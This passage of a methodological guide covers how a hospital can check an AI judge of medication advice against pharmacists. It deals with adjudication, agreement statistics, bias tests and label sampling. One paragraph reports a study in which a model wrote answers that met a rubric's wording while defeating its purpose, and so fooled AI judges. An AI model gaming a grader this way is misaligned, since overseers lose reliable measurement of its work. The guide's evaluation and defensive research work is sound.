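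The table also leaves out level noise, which more answers can't reduce. Even the 2.4% share for physicians implies that their pass rates typically differ from the average by about 6.6 percentage points. If one pharmacist judged all 192 answers, her strictness could therefore distort the pass rate more than the choice of answers does. Dividing the answers evenly among three pharmacists reduces the typical error from this source to 3.8 points. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulations, keeping track of raters' habits across items increased the number of raters needed for a reliable comparison.

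When the hospital compares two versions of the assistant, having the same pharmacist judge both versions' answers to each question mostly cancels out differences in strictness between pharmacists. In the translation data, this roughly doubled the stability of the English-to-German rankings compared with assigning the work without restrictions.

### Clearer instructions, votes and weights

Whatever the hospital chooses, some answers will receive conflicting verdicts. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers report their labelling, lists several ways to handle them, including majority votes, weighted votes, discussion, a decision by an expert, and keeping every opinion.

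Clarifying the instructions comes first because it also prevents later disputes. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts who couldn't agree on a case set it aside until the instructions had been improved. They didn't update the labels they had already agreed on, so some of those labels may reflect an older version of the rules. To avoid the same problem, the hospital should rescore its early answers. It shouldn't expect too much from wording alone, because disagreement in HealthBench was only slightly more common on criteria with more value-laden language.

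A majority vote is quick and needs no meeting. It removes errors that people make independently, but it also discards the verdict of the only person who noticed a problem. If one of three pharmacists spots that the patient takes another drug that interacts with the first, and the other two miss it, the vote will be two to one for the wrong answer.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a weighted vote that estimates each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The method starts with the majority verdicts and counts how often each rater disagrees with them. It then recalculates the verdicts with more weight on the accurate raters, updates the accuracies, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In the simplest version, a rater who is right with probability p gets the weight ln(p / (1 − p)). If three pharmacists were right 95%, 70% and 70% of the time, their weights would be 2.94,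 0.85 and 0.85, and the first would outvote the other two.

Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy helps when many raters of uneven quality each label hundreds of items. The hospital's three pharmacists have all passed an entry test and will answer perhaps a few dozen of the same items, which is too few to estimate their accuracies well. The method also estimates accuracy from consensus, so a pharmacist who often notices real errors that the others miss will look unreliable and be given less weight.

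### Adjudication

In adjudication, experts who disagree about a case review it again and settle on one judgement. The best-known evidence comes from *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), a study of diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs on a five-step scale, then reviewed those they had graded differently together until they reached consensus.

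| Method | Share of moderate or worse cases found |
|---|---|
| Each specialist alone | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority vote of the three | 88.1% |
| Adjudicated consensus | 100%, by definition |

The majority grade was below moderate in 25 of the 210 cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. The specialists discussed only photographs on which they had disagreed, so at least one of them must have graded each of those 25 differently from the others. Adjudication changed 113 of the majority grades, 97 of them to a more severe grade. This fits a task in which the usual error is to overlook something small. A missed warning in a medication answer is a similar error, so adjudication should help the pharmacists too.

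The figures make the consensus look more accurate than it is, because Krause and colleagues measured the three specialists against a standard set by those same specialists. If all three overlooked the same lesion, they never discussed the photograph, and the mistake became part of the standard.

The discussions also exposed faults in the instructions. Some specialists had used a wider area around the centre of the retina to look for signs of swelling, and the official grading scale left some boundaries between severity levels unclear. Agreeing on more precise definitions resolved many of the disputes. The specialists later said they had been more precise than they usually are in practice. An adjudicated standard may therefore be stricter than ordinary good care, so it would be unfair to compare an assistant's score on it with an informal impression of staff performance.

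Krause and colleagues used adjudicated grades for just 0.22% of their development photographs. They chose the model's settings using these 3,737 images and trained it on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades. The final model performed about as well as individual specialists. That is an attractive use of scarce experts, but the researchers also gave the model sharper images and more training data, so the study doesn't show how much the adjudicated grades contributed. The study gives better evidence that adjudicated grades made progress easier to measure. On the main accuracy measure, the new model scored 0.044 higher than the old one when judged against the adjudicated consensus, and 0.034 higher when judged against the majority vote.

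Adjudication takes a lot of time but can be limited. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a study of Thailand's screening programme, didn't adjudicate differences between no disease and mild disease, because neither leads to a referral. If two specialists still disagreed after grading an image three times, a senior specialist decided. The hospital could likewise ignore a dispute over two points for tone and discuss only disputes that would change a pass to a fail.

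The process for resolving disagreements should also keep the experts' original verdicts. In the protocol from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of AI agents, two experts label each case independently and quote the evidence for their labels. A third expert sees both explanations and the original material before deciding, and the independent labels stay on file. Without those labels, nobody could calculate agreement later or notice if one senior expert's view always prevailed.

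### When there is no single answer

Adjudication can produce a false consensus if the field hasn't settled the question. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full spread of verdicts, so that a test can distinguish a wrong answer from one that matches the view of a minority of physicians. With three pharmacists, an answer can only get zero, one, two or three passes, but that is enough to report the assistant's score separately for unanimous and disputed answers. The pharmacists can also rewrite the criterion to accept either blood-test schedule.

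The ward still needs one dose and one date, so someone has to choose. The hospital can let one principal expert decide, most naturally the pharmacist responsible for the protocol. This is fast and gives the engineer a single standard, but her strictness and blind spots enter every label, and without other experts' labels, no one can spot them by comparison. A single expert may also be inconsistent. In one pathology study, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reread the same atypia slides repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. A sensible compromise is to let the principal expert settle questions of policy while colleagues independently judge a sample of the same answers.

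### A workflow from legal AI

Thomson Reuters combined several of these remedies when it built its own AI model for law, tax and journalism. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe the labelling process in an appendix:

1. Match experts to the task by sub-specialty, since a tax lawyer may not be able to judge a securities question.
2. Check the draft instructions for common faults, such as ambiguous definitions and edge cases that nobody has addressed. A study they cite found at least one such fault in 77% of the guidelines it examined.
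3. Have the experts independently label a small batch with many difficult cases, discuss the differences, and revise the instructions.
4. Have them label the full set independently and calculate their agreement.
5. Return only the disputed items for discussion, and let a neutral expert, chosen in advance, break any deadlock.
6. Use the reconciled labels as the reference, and use the remaining disputes to improve the instructions and the AI judge's criteria.

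According to Chen, Parker and colleagues, what matters most is that experts label before they talk to each other. If they talk first, their agreement may only reflect who spoke first. The advice is plausible and fits what happened in the eye study, but it rests on the company's experience, and the appendix gives no agreement figures from before and after.

The hospital could follow this process with 24 answers. Having all three pharmacists read them would take 12 hours of expert time. At HealthBench's rate of disagreement, the pharmacists would split on about eight of the 24, and discussing each of those for five minutes would take another two hours of expert time. If the neutral expert has to come from outside, a transplant pharmacist at another hospital could be on call by phone. The agreement figure will be rough. If two of the pharmacists agree on 19 of the 24 answers, their true rate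 of agreement could be from about 60% to 91%.

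## Building an AI judge and checking it against experts

If the hospital group has followed the steps so far, its pharmacists have judged 64 answers: 30 while explaining their reasons, 10 to try out the rubric, and 24 to settle their disagreements. They have about 18 hours left, enough for 108 more readings, which would still leave more than 1,800 answers in the log unread. An AI judge can score all of them with the pharmacists' criteria, but the hospital needs to know which of the judge's verdicts to believe.

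### Dividing the labels

The hospital needs expert labels for three purposes, and it should use different answers for each.

| Set | Purpose | The hospital's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Show the judge how to apply the criteria | Six of the 30 that a pharmacist judged aloud |
| Development | Find and fix the judge's mistakes | The other 58 |
| Held-out | Measure the finished judge | 100 new answers, drawn at random from the log |

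Labelling the held-out answers would take 16 hours and 40 minutes of pharmacist time, with one pharmacist per answer. All answers about the same patient should go into the same set, so that the judge isn't tested on a case used to build it.

The engineer should run the held-out test only once. Suppose he tries ten versions of the judge's instructions on the same 100 answers and keeps the best. If all ten really agree with the pharmacists 75% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 82% by luck.

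The pharmacists should also record their verdicts before they see the judge's. In RubricsTree, a Google system for scoring health advice (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), software selects the criteria that apply to each question. Its selections matched the experts' 81% of the time when the experts chose from scratch, and more often when they reviewed the software's selections. Zhang and colleagues take the higher figure as support for the software, but people may also approve a finished list too readily.

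### Instructing the judge

Each request gives the judge the question, the patient's record, the answer and one criterion. The judge returns a verdict and a short reason. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes free software for building such judges, uses a separate request for each criterion because when a model scores several together, its score on one tends to influence the others. Its judges can also reply "cannot assess". The hospital needs that option because some records lack a recent kidney result, and a forced verdict would be a guess. A pharmacist can look at those cases.

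The engineer then adds a few labelled examples, with about as many passes as failures so that they don't bias the judge toward one verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on students' chemistry answers that people had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. With five examples, the judge's accuracy on 819 held-out verdicts rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong, so the engineer should check each change for new errors. In earlier work, a small model trained on most of the 1,240 graded answers reached 86.8%. Training a dedicated judge may therefore be better for a team with a thousand labels, but the hospital doesn't have that many.

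The hospital could also show the judge what experts thought of a different answer to the same question. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made judges more reliable, although its labels came from crowd workers and concerned privacy. The hospital could try this when a new version of the assistant answers old questions. It would need labels on new questions for the final check, because the pharmacists' old comments may reveal the right verdict.

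An AI judge can explain a criterion correctly and still return the wrong verdict. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) gave their judges deliberately good and bad answers. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer consisting only of questions failed this criterion, then marked it as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same mistake without giving a reason.

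The hospital's rubric has a similar trap. The criterion "States a fact about the patient that is not in the record" carries a negative weight, so an answer that meets it loses points. The engineer should test every criterion on at least one answer that clearly meets it and one that clearly doesn't.

### Why experts' agreement is the yardstick

Pharmacists don't always agree with one another, so the judge can't be expected to always agree with them. Suppose two pharmacists give the same pass-or-fail verdict on 75% of answers. If every answer has one right verdict, and both make independent mistakes at the same rate, each is right about 85% of the time (0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75). A judge that was always right would agree with either of them on only about 85% of answers, and a judge as accurate as the pharmacists, making its own independent mistakes, would agree on about 75%. Agreement of 95% would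 be suspicious, and the engineer should check whether the judge had access to the labels.

This yardstick is only useful if the experts agree reasonably well. If they give the same verdict only 55% of the time, a judge can match that rate by doing little better than chance, so the hospital should fix the criterion first.

A useless judge can also have high percentage agreement. In the earlier example, two pharmacists each passed 40 of 50 answers and agreed with each other on 80%. A judge that passed every answer would also agree with each pharmacist on 80%, but its kappa would be zero and it would never flag a dangerous answer.

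Correlation has a different weakness, because it can be high even if the judge marks everything too harshly. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 models with people on 1,994 answers, each marked by three trained annotators. The scores of 36 models correlated at 0.80 or higher with the average human score. Only 27 of these also agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.801).

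The best model's kappa was 0.813, slightly above the human figure. But the models and the annotators all had a correct answer to compare with, which makes judging much easier. The hospital can get some of this benefit by giving its judge the tacrolimus protocol.

### Two checks from 2025

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI used the same measure in 2025 for GDPval, a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For the 220 published tasks, professionals in the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

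Agreement on each piece of work is 1 − |H − A|, where H is the expert's verdict and A is the grader's. A verdict is 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. If only one of the two verdicts is a tie, agreement is 0.5. Overall agreement was 66% between the grader and the experts, and 71% among the experts.

Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time. The experts were 21 points above that level and the grader 16, so the five-point gap is nearly a quarter of the experts' margin over chance. The grader, which OpenAI made, also agreed with experts less often when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models. Agreement among experts and between the grader and experts was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's and loses more often. Developers usually want to compare strong models, for which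 the grader is least reliable.

The grader also couldn't handle 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they required internet access or a programming language that it couldn't run, so Patwardhan and colleagues excluded them. They released the grader as an experimental service and still recommend expert comparisons.

OpenAI also made HealthBench and checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians in 2025. It measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the physicians' verdicts of that kind that it matches. Physicians marked 77% of HealthBench's criteria as met, so a judge that always gave the verdict "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 and did better than the average physician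 in five of the test's seven themes.

In the newest comparable study, from October 2026, Han and Kim gave HealthBench cases to five newer judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and compared their majority verdict with the physicians' majority. Macro F1 was 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading prompt and 0.681 when the judges received the annotation guideline and returned only a score. The comparison excluded cases on which physicians were tied, three of the judges were small models, and all five ran at low reasoning settings, so these figures don't show that judges have got worse. Changing the prompt alone moved macro F1 by about 0.06, so the hospital has to check the exact model, prompt and criteria it plans to use.

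Results from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski et al., 2024) compared AI judges with dietitians and psychologists. The judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64%.

### How much 100 labels can show

Suppose the hospital's judge agrees with the pharmacists on 80 of the 100 held-out answers, and the pharmacists agree with one another 75% of the time. The 95% interval for the judge's true agreement rate runs from about 71% to 87%, so the judge could still agree with the pharmacists less often than they agree with one another.

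With 100 labels, the judge would have to agree on at least 84 for the whole interval to lie above 75%. If it continued to agree on 80%, the hospital would need almost 290 labels, or 48 hours of reading. These calculations treat the 75% as exact, although the hospital would be estimating it from only 24 answers.

The hospital could aim only to show that the judge is at most ten points worse than a pharmacist. Agreement on 80 of 100 would be enough, because the bottom of the interval (71%) is above 65%. The hospital has to choose this margin before it sees the result, because afterwards it can always find one that the judge meets.

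Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a formal version of this idea in 2025, called the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three experts who have all labelled the same items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each item, see whether the judge or the expert who was left out agrees better with the remaining experts. If they do equally well, both get credit.
3. Test statistically whether the judge's success rate is higher than that expert's rate minus a chosen margin.
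4. Repeat this for every expert. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The margin accounts for experts costing more than a judge, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the humans are experts. A judge can therefore pass while being clearly worse than the people it replaces. That may be acceptable for tone, but 20 points is a large margin for doses. Calderon and colleagues also recommend 50 to 100 items. Having three pharmacists read 50 answers would take 25 hours, which is more than the hospital has left.

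### Can judges improve the criteria without experts?

Expert labels are expensive, so developers may want to improve the criteria using only AI judges. If several judges score the same answers and disagree about one criterion, its wording is probably unclear, and another model can rewrite it.

Han and Kim tested this on three datasets with existing human labels. A model split the rubrics into 75 smaller criteria, and five judges applied them to a development set. The model then rewrote up to half of the criteria for each quality, starting with those the judges disagreed on most. It had access to the judges' reasons but no human labels. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other criteria.

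| Dataset | Source of human labels | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Experts | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | Physicians | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Dialogue | Annotators, not experts | +0.027 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows can't be compared. Only the first gain among judges met the standard that Han and Kim set in advance. The control edits produced almost none of that gain, so choosing the disputed criteria made a difference. But the judges came no closer to people's judgements on any of the three datasets.

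A likely reason is that the model had no information about which reading the experts intended. If a model rewrites the pharmacists' criterion on early monitoring without their input, the new version could easily accept "monitor closely" as enough. All five judges would then agree, but they would pass answers that don't give the ward a date for the blood test.

The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, partly because the edits affected only 15% of the medical cases and physicians themselves often disagree on those cases. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreements to find unclear criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean. This would suit the hospital, because asking a pharmacist about five disputed phrases takes much less time than having her read another 50 answers.

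Other methods do report gains, but they change different things. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, also select criteria without human labels, but they discard the disputed ones instead of rewriting them. Each criterion gets a score:

(1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + answers judged)

If the judges all agree on 18 of 20 answers, the criterion scores 19/22, or 86%. The method keeps criteria that score above a chosen threshold. On JudgmentBench, the legal test from earlier, this filtering raised the judges' kappa with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

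This doesn't contradict Han and Kim, because the higher figure covers only the criteria that remain, just as removing the hardest questions from an exam raises the average mark. Chen, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that graders may consistently apply a criterion that experts don't endorse. If the hospital's judges disagree about whether an answer leaves out an important warning, dropping that criterion would make the scores more reliable but the test less useful.

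For RubricsTree, eight health researchers and engineers and a lead physician reviewed about 4,000 real questions and wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. In a separate check with six experts, the judge had a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an older judge that used general principles. The improvement is large, but only one of the six experts was a physician. Zhang and colleagues call the two panels "mostly disjoint" and describe the physician on each in nearly the same words, so it may be the same person. If so, the result may partly reflect the physician's agreement with their own criteria.

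*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) used human comparisons, though from general collections rather than from specialists in one field. It kept the criteria on which the answer people preferred usually scored higher. With this selection, judges picked the preferred answer 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%.

They also had a model write answers that followed a criterion's wording but defeated its purpose. At first, 46.4% of these attempts fooled the judge, and revising the criteria reduced this to 36.0%. Agreement among the judges barely changed, and the rubrics with the highest agreement weren't the hardest to fool. The hospital should run a test like this before it uses the judge's scores as a reward, because training will reinforce any answers that exploit the same weaknesses.

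### Length, order and the judge's own style

AI judges tend to favour wordy answers, the answer shown first, and text that resembles their own. People have some of these biases too, but an AI judge applies them to every answer in the log.

Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge to classify chatbot replies as too short, too long or about right. It identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. The test used 100 artificial conversations, so the difference between these figures matters more than their exact values.

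The engineer can look for such biases without using any of the pharmacists' time:

- **Length:** Have a model pad 20 development answers with sentences that add no information. The scores should stay the same.
- **Order:** In comparisons, show each pair in both orders. If the judge changes its choice, count the result as a tie.
- **Consistency:** Score the same answers three times. In Han and Kim's test on news summaries, GPT-6 Luna's scores differed between two runs about 25% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5's differed about 2% of the time.

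A judge's preference for its own style is harder to detect, because the judge may give high scores to its maker's models when their answers really are better. The engineer has to compare the judge's scores with the pharmacists' separately for each model family. If the judge scores one family two points higher than the pharmacists do but matches them on the others, it is probably biased.

The simplest precaution is to choose a judge from a different company than the assistant's model. A panel of judges should also come from several companies, so its members are less likely to share blind spots. On all of Han and Kim's datasets, three Claude models agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did. The models in the two groups also differed in size, so shared training may not be the only reason.

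### Sorting the errors by severity

An agreement of 80% could come from the following results on the held-out answers.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist passes | 70 | 10 |
| Pharmacist fails | 10 | 10 |

The judge missed half of the 20 bad answers, and its true miss rate could be between about 30% and 70%. One in eight of the answers it passed was bad. If the hospital used it to screen the rest of the log and the pharmacists read only the answers it failed, they would never see about half of the bad ones.

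A pharmacist should next sort the ten missed answers by the harm they could do. Patwardhan and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5 work that experts had ranked below a professional's. Other experts rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis, and about 26% as bad but not dangerous. Most often, they found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's work.

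Some of the judge's apparent mistakes will similarly turn out to be mistakes by the pharmacist. Correcting those labels is useful, but the hospital should still report the original 80% agreement, because if the pharmacists reconsider only the answers on which the judge disagreed with them, that figure can't fall.

A random sample will contain few dangerous answers. If the sample has five and the judge catches them all, it could still be missing up to 45% of such answers. The engineer can create more by changing the dose or deleting the blood test in sound answers, and a pharmacist can confirm 30 of these in an hour at two minutes each. If the judge catches all 30, its miss rate for planted errors of this kind is probably below 10%, though real errors may be harder to spot.

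The planted errors should include omissions. When Zhang and colleagues gave a health assistant false patient readings, RubricsTree scored the resulting answers lower than the originals at least 97% of the time. When they removed important care instructions instead, the rate fell to between 63% and 76%.

### What the judge may decide alone

The hospital should make this decision for each criterion, because one overall figure can combine excellent verdicts on simple facts with poor ones on clinical judgement. The judge can work alone on a criterion if it agrees with the pharmacists about as well as they agree with one another, and if its remaining mistakes would do little harm. If the test results allow it, the hospital could divide the work like this:

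| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does the answer name a sign of excess tacrolimus? | The judge, with regular spot checks |
| Does the dose follow the protocol? | A simple program if the dose is easy to extract, with a pharmacist checking every failure |
| Does the answer invent a fact about the patient? | The judge flags it and a pharmacist decides |
| Is an important warning missing for this patient? | A pharmacist |
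| Is the new version safe enough to install? | The pharmacists, using the judge's scores as one piece of evidence |

Spot checks should include answers that the judge passed. If the pharmacists read only the answers it failed, they will see where it is too strict but won't find the errors it missed. The hospital can also use the held-out labels to correct the judge's average score for known errors, even if many individual verdicts are unreliable.

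This division of work applies only to the judge the hospital tested. If the supplier replaces the underlying model, or the engineer edits a criterion, the judge should score the development answers again. If many verdicts change, the old held-out result no longer applies, and the pharmacists will have to label some new answers.

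## Spending a small number of expert labels

The three pharmacists have time for 108 more readings, and the current plan is to use 100 of them on answers drawn at random from the log. There are other ways to choose the answers, and the method affects which errors the pharmacists will find and what the hospital group can conclude about the 1,900 answers left unread.

### Random, stratified and severity-weighted samples

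In a random sample, every answer has the same chance of reaching a pharmacist, so the sample's pass rate is an unbiased estimate of the log's pass rate, however well the judge performs. If the pharmacists pass 80 of 100 sampled answers, the 95% margin of error is about ±7.8 percentage points. But the pharmacists spend much of their time reading easy answers.

For a stratified sample, the engineer sorts the log into groups and draws at random within each. Suppose a keyword search finds 500 answers about interacting drugs, half of which are bad, while one in ten of the other 1,500 is bad. (These figures are invented, but they keep the overall pass rate at 80%.) Drawing 25 answers from the first group and 75 from the second narrows the margin to ±7.1 points, because each group's share of the sample no longer varies by chance. Drawing 36 and 64 instead narrows it to ±6.9, because verdicts vary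 more in the first group. With that split, the engineer has to weight the two pass rates by each group's share of the log, 25% and 75%.

A severity-weighted sample includes more of the answers in which an error would do the most harm. For example, the engineer might make answers that state a tacrolimus dose three times as likely to be selected as the others. The pharmacists would probably find more dangerous answers this way, but the estimate of the overall pass rate could become less certain, because the extra readings don't necessarily go to the kinds of answers on which verdicts vary most.

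The same reasoning applies when the hospital decides which new answers a person should check. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, weighs the harm from an undetected AI error against the effort of human review. Review is worthwhile if the chance of an error multiplied by the harm from missing it is greater than the effort of the review. If a missed dose error does as much damage as losing 100 hours of work, a ten-minute review is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 600. If missing an unclear sentence wastes 20 minutes, the chance must exceed 1 in 2. The threshold depends heavily on the figure for harm, which the hospital has to set itself.

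### Letting the judge choose

Active selection uses the AI judge to decide which answers the experts should label. The simplest signal is the judge's uncertainty, as when it gives an answer a 60% chance of being good. Another is disagreement among several judges, though this can't reveal errors they all make. A third is expected information, which is how much labeling an answer would probably improve the estimate.

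Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give a method that uses uncertainty and still produces a fair average. This version uses the square root of the judge's expected error, which *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) gives as the best rule for estimating an average:

1. For each answer, the judge estimates the chance that it is good. The chance that the judge's verdict is wrong is whichever is smaller, that number or one minus it.
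2. The engineer takes the square root of the chance of error.
3. He scales these values so that they add up to 100, the number of labels he can afford. The result is each answer's selection probability.
4. For each answer, a random draw with that probability decides whether a pharmacist reads it.
5. He records the selection probability and later divides by it, so that an answer with a 4% chance of selection stands for 25 answers.

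Suppose the judge gives 1,500 answers a 95% chance of being good and the other 500 a 70% chance. The chances of error are 5% and 30%, and their square roots are 0.22 and 0.55. After scaling, the selection probabilities are about 3.7% and 9.0%, so the pharmacists read about 55 answers from the first group and 45 from the second.

Suppose the judge's estimates were too low, and the true failure rates are 10% and 50%. The pharmacists would fail about 5.5 of the 55 answers from the first group and 22.5 of the 45 from the second, so the raw failure rate in the sample would be 28%, compared with 20% in the log. Dividing each failure by its selection probability corrects this. Each failure in the first group then counts as about 27 answers and each in the second as about 11, which gives 150 + 250 = 400 bad answers, or 20% of the log.

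Zrnic and Candès also add the judge's predictions to the estimate:

estimate = average over all answers of [f + (Y − f) × ξ / π]

Here f is the judge's prediction, Y is the expert's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), π is the selection probability, and ξ is 1 if an expert read the answer and 0 if not. For unread answers, the second term is zero, leaving only the prediction. On average, ξ/π equals 1, so the predictions cancel out and the expected result is the average of Y. This holds however bad the judge is, provided every answer has some chance of selection. If the engineer never selects the answers the judge is most confident about, the experts can't catch the judge's errors on them.

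The same problem affects comparisons. Evaluation platforms often use earlier votes to choose which two models people should compare next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that frequently compared pairs then get too much influence. If the statistical model behind the ranking doesn't fit people's preferences exactly, the order can be wrong however many votes the platform collects. Their method also divides by the selection probabilities, and it reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% in synthetic experiments.

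### Does active selection save labels?

In the invented example, the square-root rule saves very few labels. By Zrnic and Candès's variance formula, it gives a margin of ±7.2 points, compared with ±7.4 when all answers are equally likely to be chosen. That improvement is equivalent to about five extra labels. If the engineer instead selects answers in direct proportion to the chance of error, the margin grows to ±8.4. The pharmacists then read only 33 of the answers the judge is confident about, and each one they find the judge got wrong counts as 45 answers.

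Zrnic and Candès report much larger savings, more than 80% of the labels that classical methods need. Their data came from opinion surveys, the census and protein research, so the figure is a poor guide to the savings possible with AI judges. Two later papers warn that the method depends on good estimates of uncertainty. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that poor estimates can lead to noisy results and wide intervals. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, call the approach brittle when these estimates are noisy, and replace the fixed rule with one learned from data. They tested it on medical images, among other things.

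AI judges can be poor at estimating their own uncertainty. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict the rolls of 500 loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no useful information, but only 15 when it had a strong description and its predictions were almost perfect. Sending the least confident predictions for labelling worked no better than choosing at random.

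Lail's main point is that a judge's uncertainty has two sources. The judge may not have learned what experts would say, which more labels can fix, or the experts may disagree with each other, in which case another label adds little. If pharmacists are evenly split over two blood-test schedules, a good judge should predict a 50% pass rate, and a rule that selects cases only by uncertainty would keep sending the pharmacists similar cases.

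He tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 crowd workers rather than experts, and sent a tenth of the pairs for another label. Choosing pairs by the judge's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far did about as well, removing 14.3. But most answers in the hospital's log have no labels, so choosing those with the fewest would mean picking at random among the unlabelled ones.

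Routing only the hard cases to a better judge has had mixed results too. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), small, fast models judged every item and passed the uncertain ones to a stronger AI judge, Claude Opus. With the weakest first model, routing beat random escalation by 1.5 to 5 points, but coming within one point of Opus's accuracy on one benchmark required escalating 80% of the items. With a better first model, escalating 10% gave 90.7% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for Opus alone. On a harder benchmark, the same model escalated 60% and still fell two points short of Opus. Routing therefore reduces escalation most when the first judge is already good. Sending the uncertain items to a transplant pharmacist may not bring the same benefit as sending them to a stronger AI judge.

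Selection can also fail to help. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four selection strategies for training a detector of hate speech on TikTok, and none reliably beat random sampling, whether people or language models supplied the labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing pairs of answers to train on. Both papers study training, not measurement, but they still give good reason to sample at random by default. With only 100 labels, the hospital would do better to stratify its sample by drug or ward, which gains about as much as selection without depending on the judge's confidence.

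### Correcting the judge's average

The judge can score all 1,900 remaining answers at almost no cost. If it passes 80% of them, the sampling margin is only ±1.8 points, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's errors. If the judge is ten points too lenient, the hospital will have a precise estimate that is about ten points too high.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the expert labels to correct the judge's average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it like this:

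estimate = (experts' pass rate on the sample) + λ × (judge's pass rate on the rest − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The weight λ sets how much the judge's scores affect the estimate. Suppose the pharmacists pass 80 of the 100 answers, while the judge passes 84 of the same 100 but only 80% of the rest of the log. The judge's scores suggest that the sample was slightly easier than the rest. With λ = 0.48, the estimate is 80 + 0.48 × (80 − 84), or about 78%.

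A biased judge doesn't bias this estimate. If the judge is ten points too lenient, both of its pass rates rise by ten points and the difference stays the same. The sample is random, so the expected difference is zero and the second term adds no bias for any weight fixed in advance. It only corrects for chance differences between the sample and the rest. This argument would fail if the engineer picked the 100 answers because they looked interesting.

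The weight affects the precision. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the best weight and the resulting variance for differences between two systems, and the same algebra applies to a single pass rate. If the judge and the pharmacists pass similar shares, the best weight is r × N/(N + n), and the variance is:

variance = (s²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(N + n))

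Here s² is the variance of the expert labels, r is the correlation between the judge and the experts, n is the number of labelled answers and N the number of unlabelled ones. With an 80% pass rate, s² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With n = 100 and N = 1,900, N/(N + n) is 0.95. (Leaving out the 64 answers used to develop the judge would barely change this.)

| Judge's correlation with the pharmacists | Agreement, if both pass 80% | 95% margin | Equivalent number of labels |
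|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | – | ±7.8 points | 100 |
| 0.375 | 80% | ±7.3 points | 115 |
| 0.5 | 84% | ±6.8 points | 131 |
| 0.8 | 94% | ±4.9 points | 255 |

The second row shows the hospital's own judge, which missed half of the bad answers. It helps only as much as 15 extra labels would, or two and a half hours of reading. Giving it full weight (λ = 1), as the original method did, would make the margin ±8.9 points, which is wider than it would be without the judge.

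A judge probably can't reach the correlation in the last row, because its correlation with a single expert can't exceed the square root of the experts' reliability. If the pharmacists are as reliable as the HealthBench physicians (0.36), the limit is 0.6, and even a perfect judge would make 100 labels only as useful as about 152. A correlation of 0.8 is more realistic for a criterion on which experts nearly always agree, such as whether the answer gives a date for the next blood test.

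### What small samples can support

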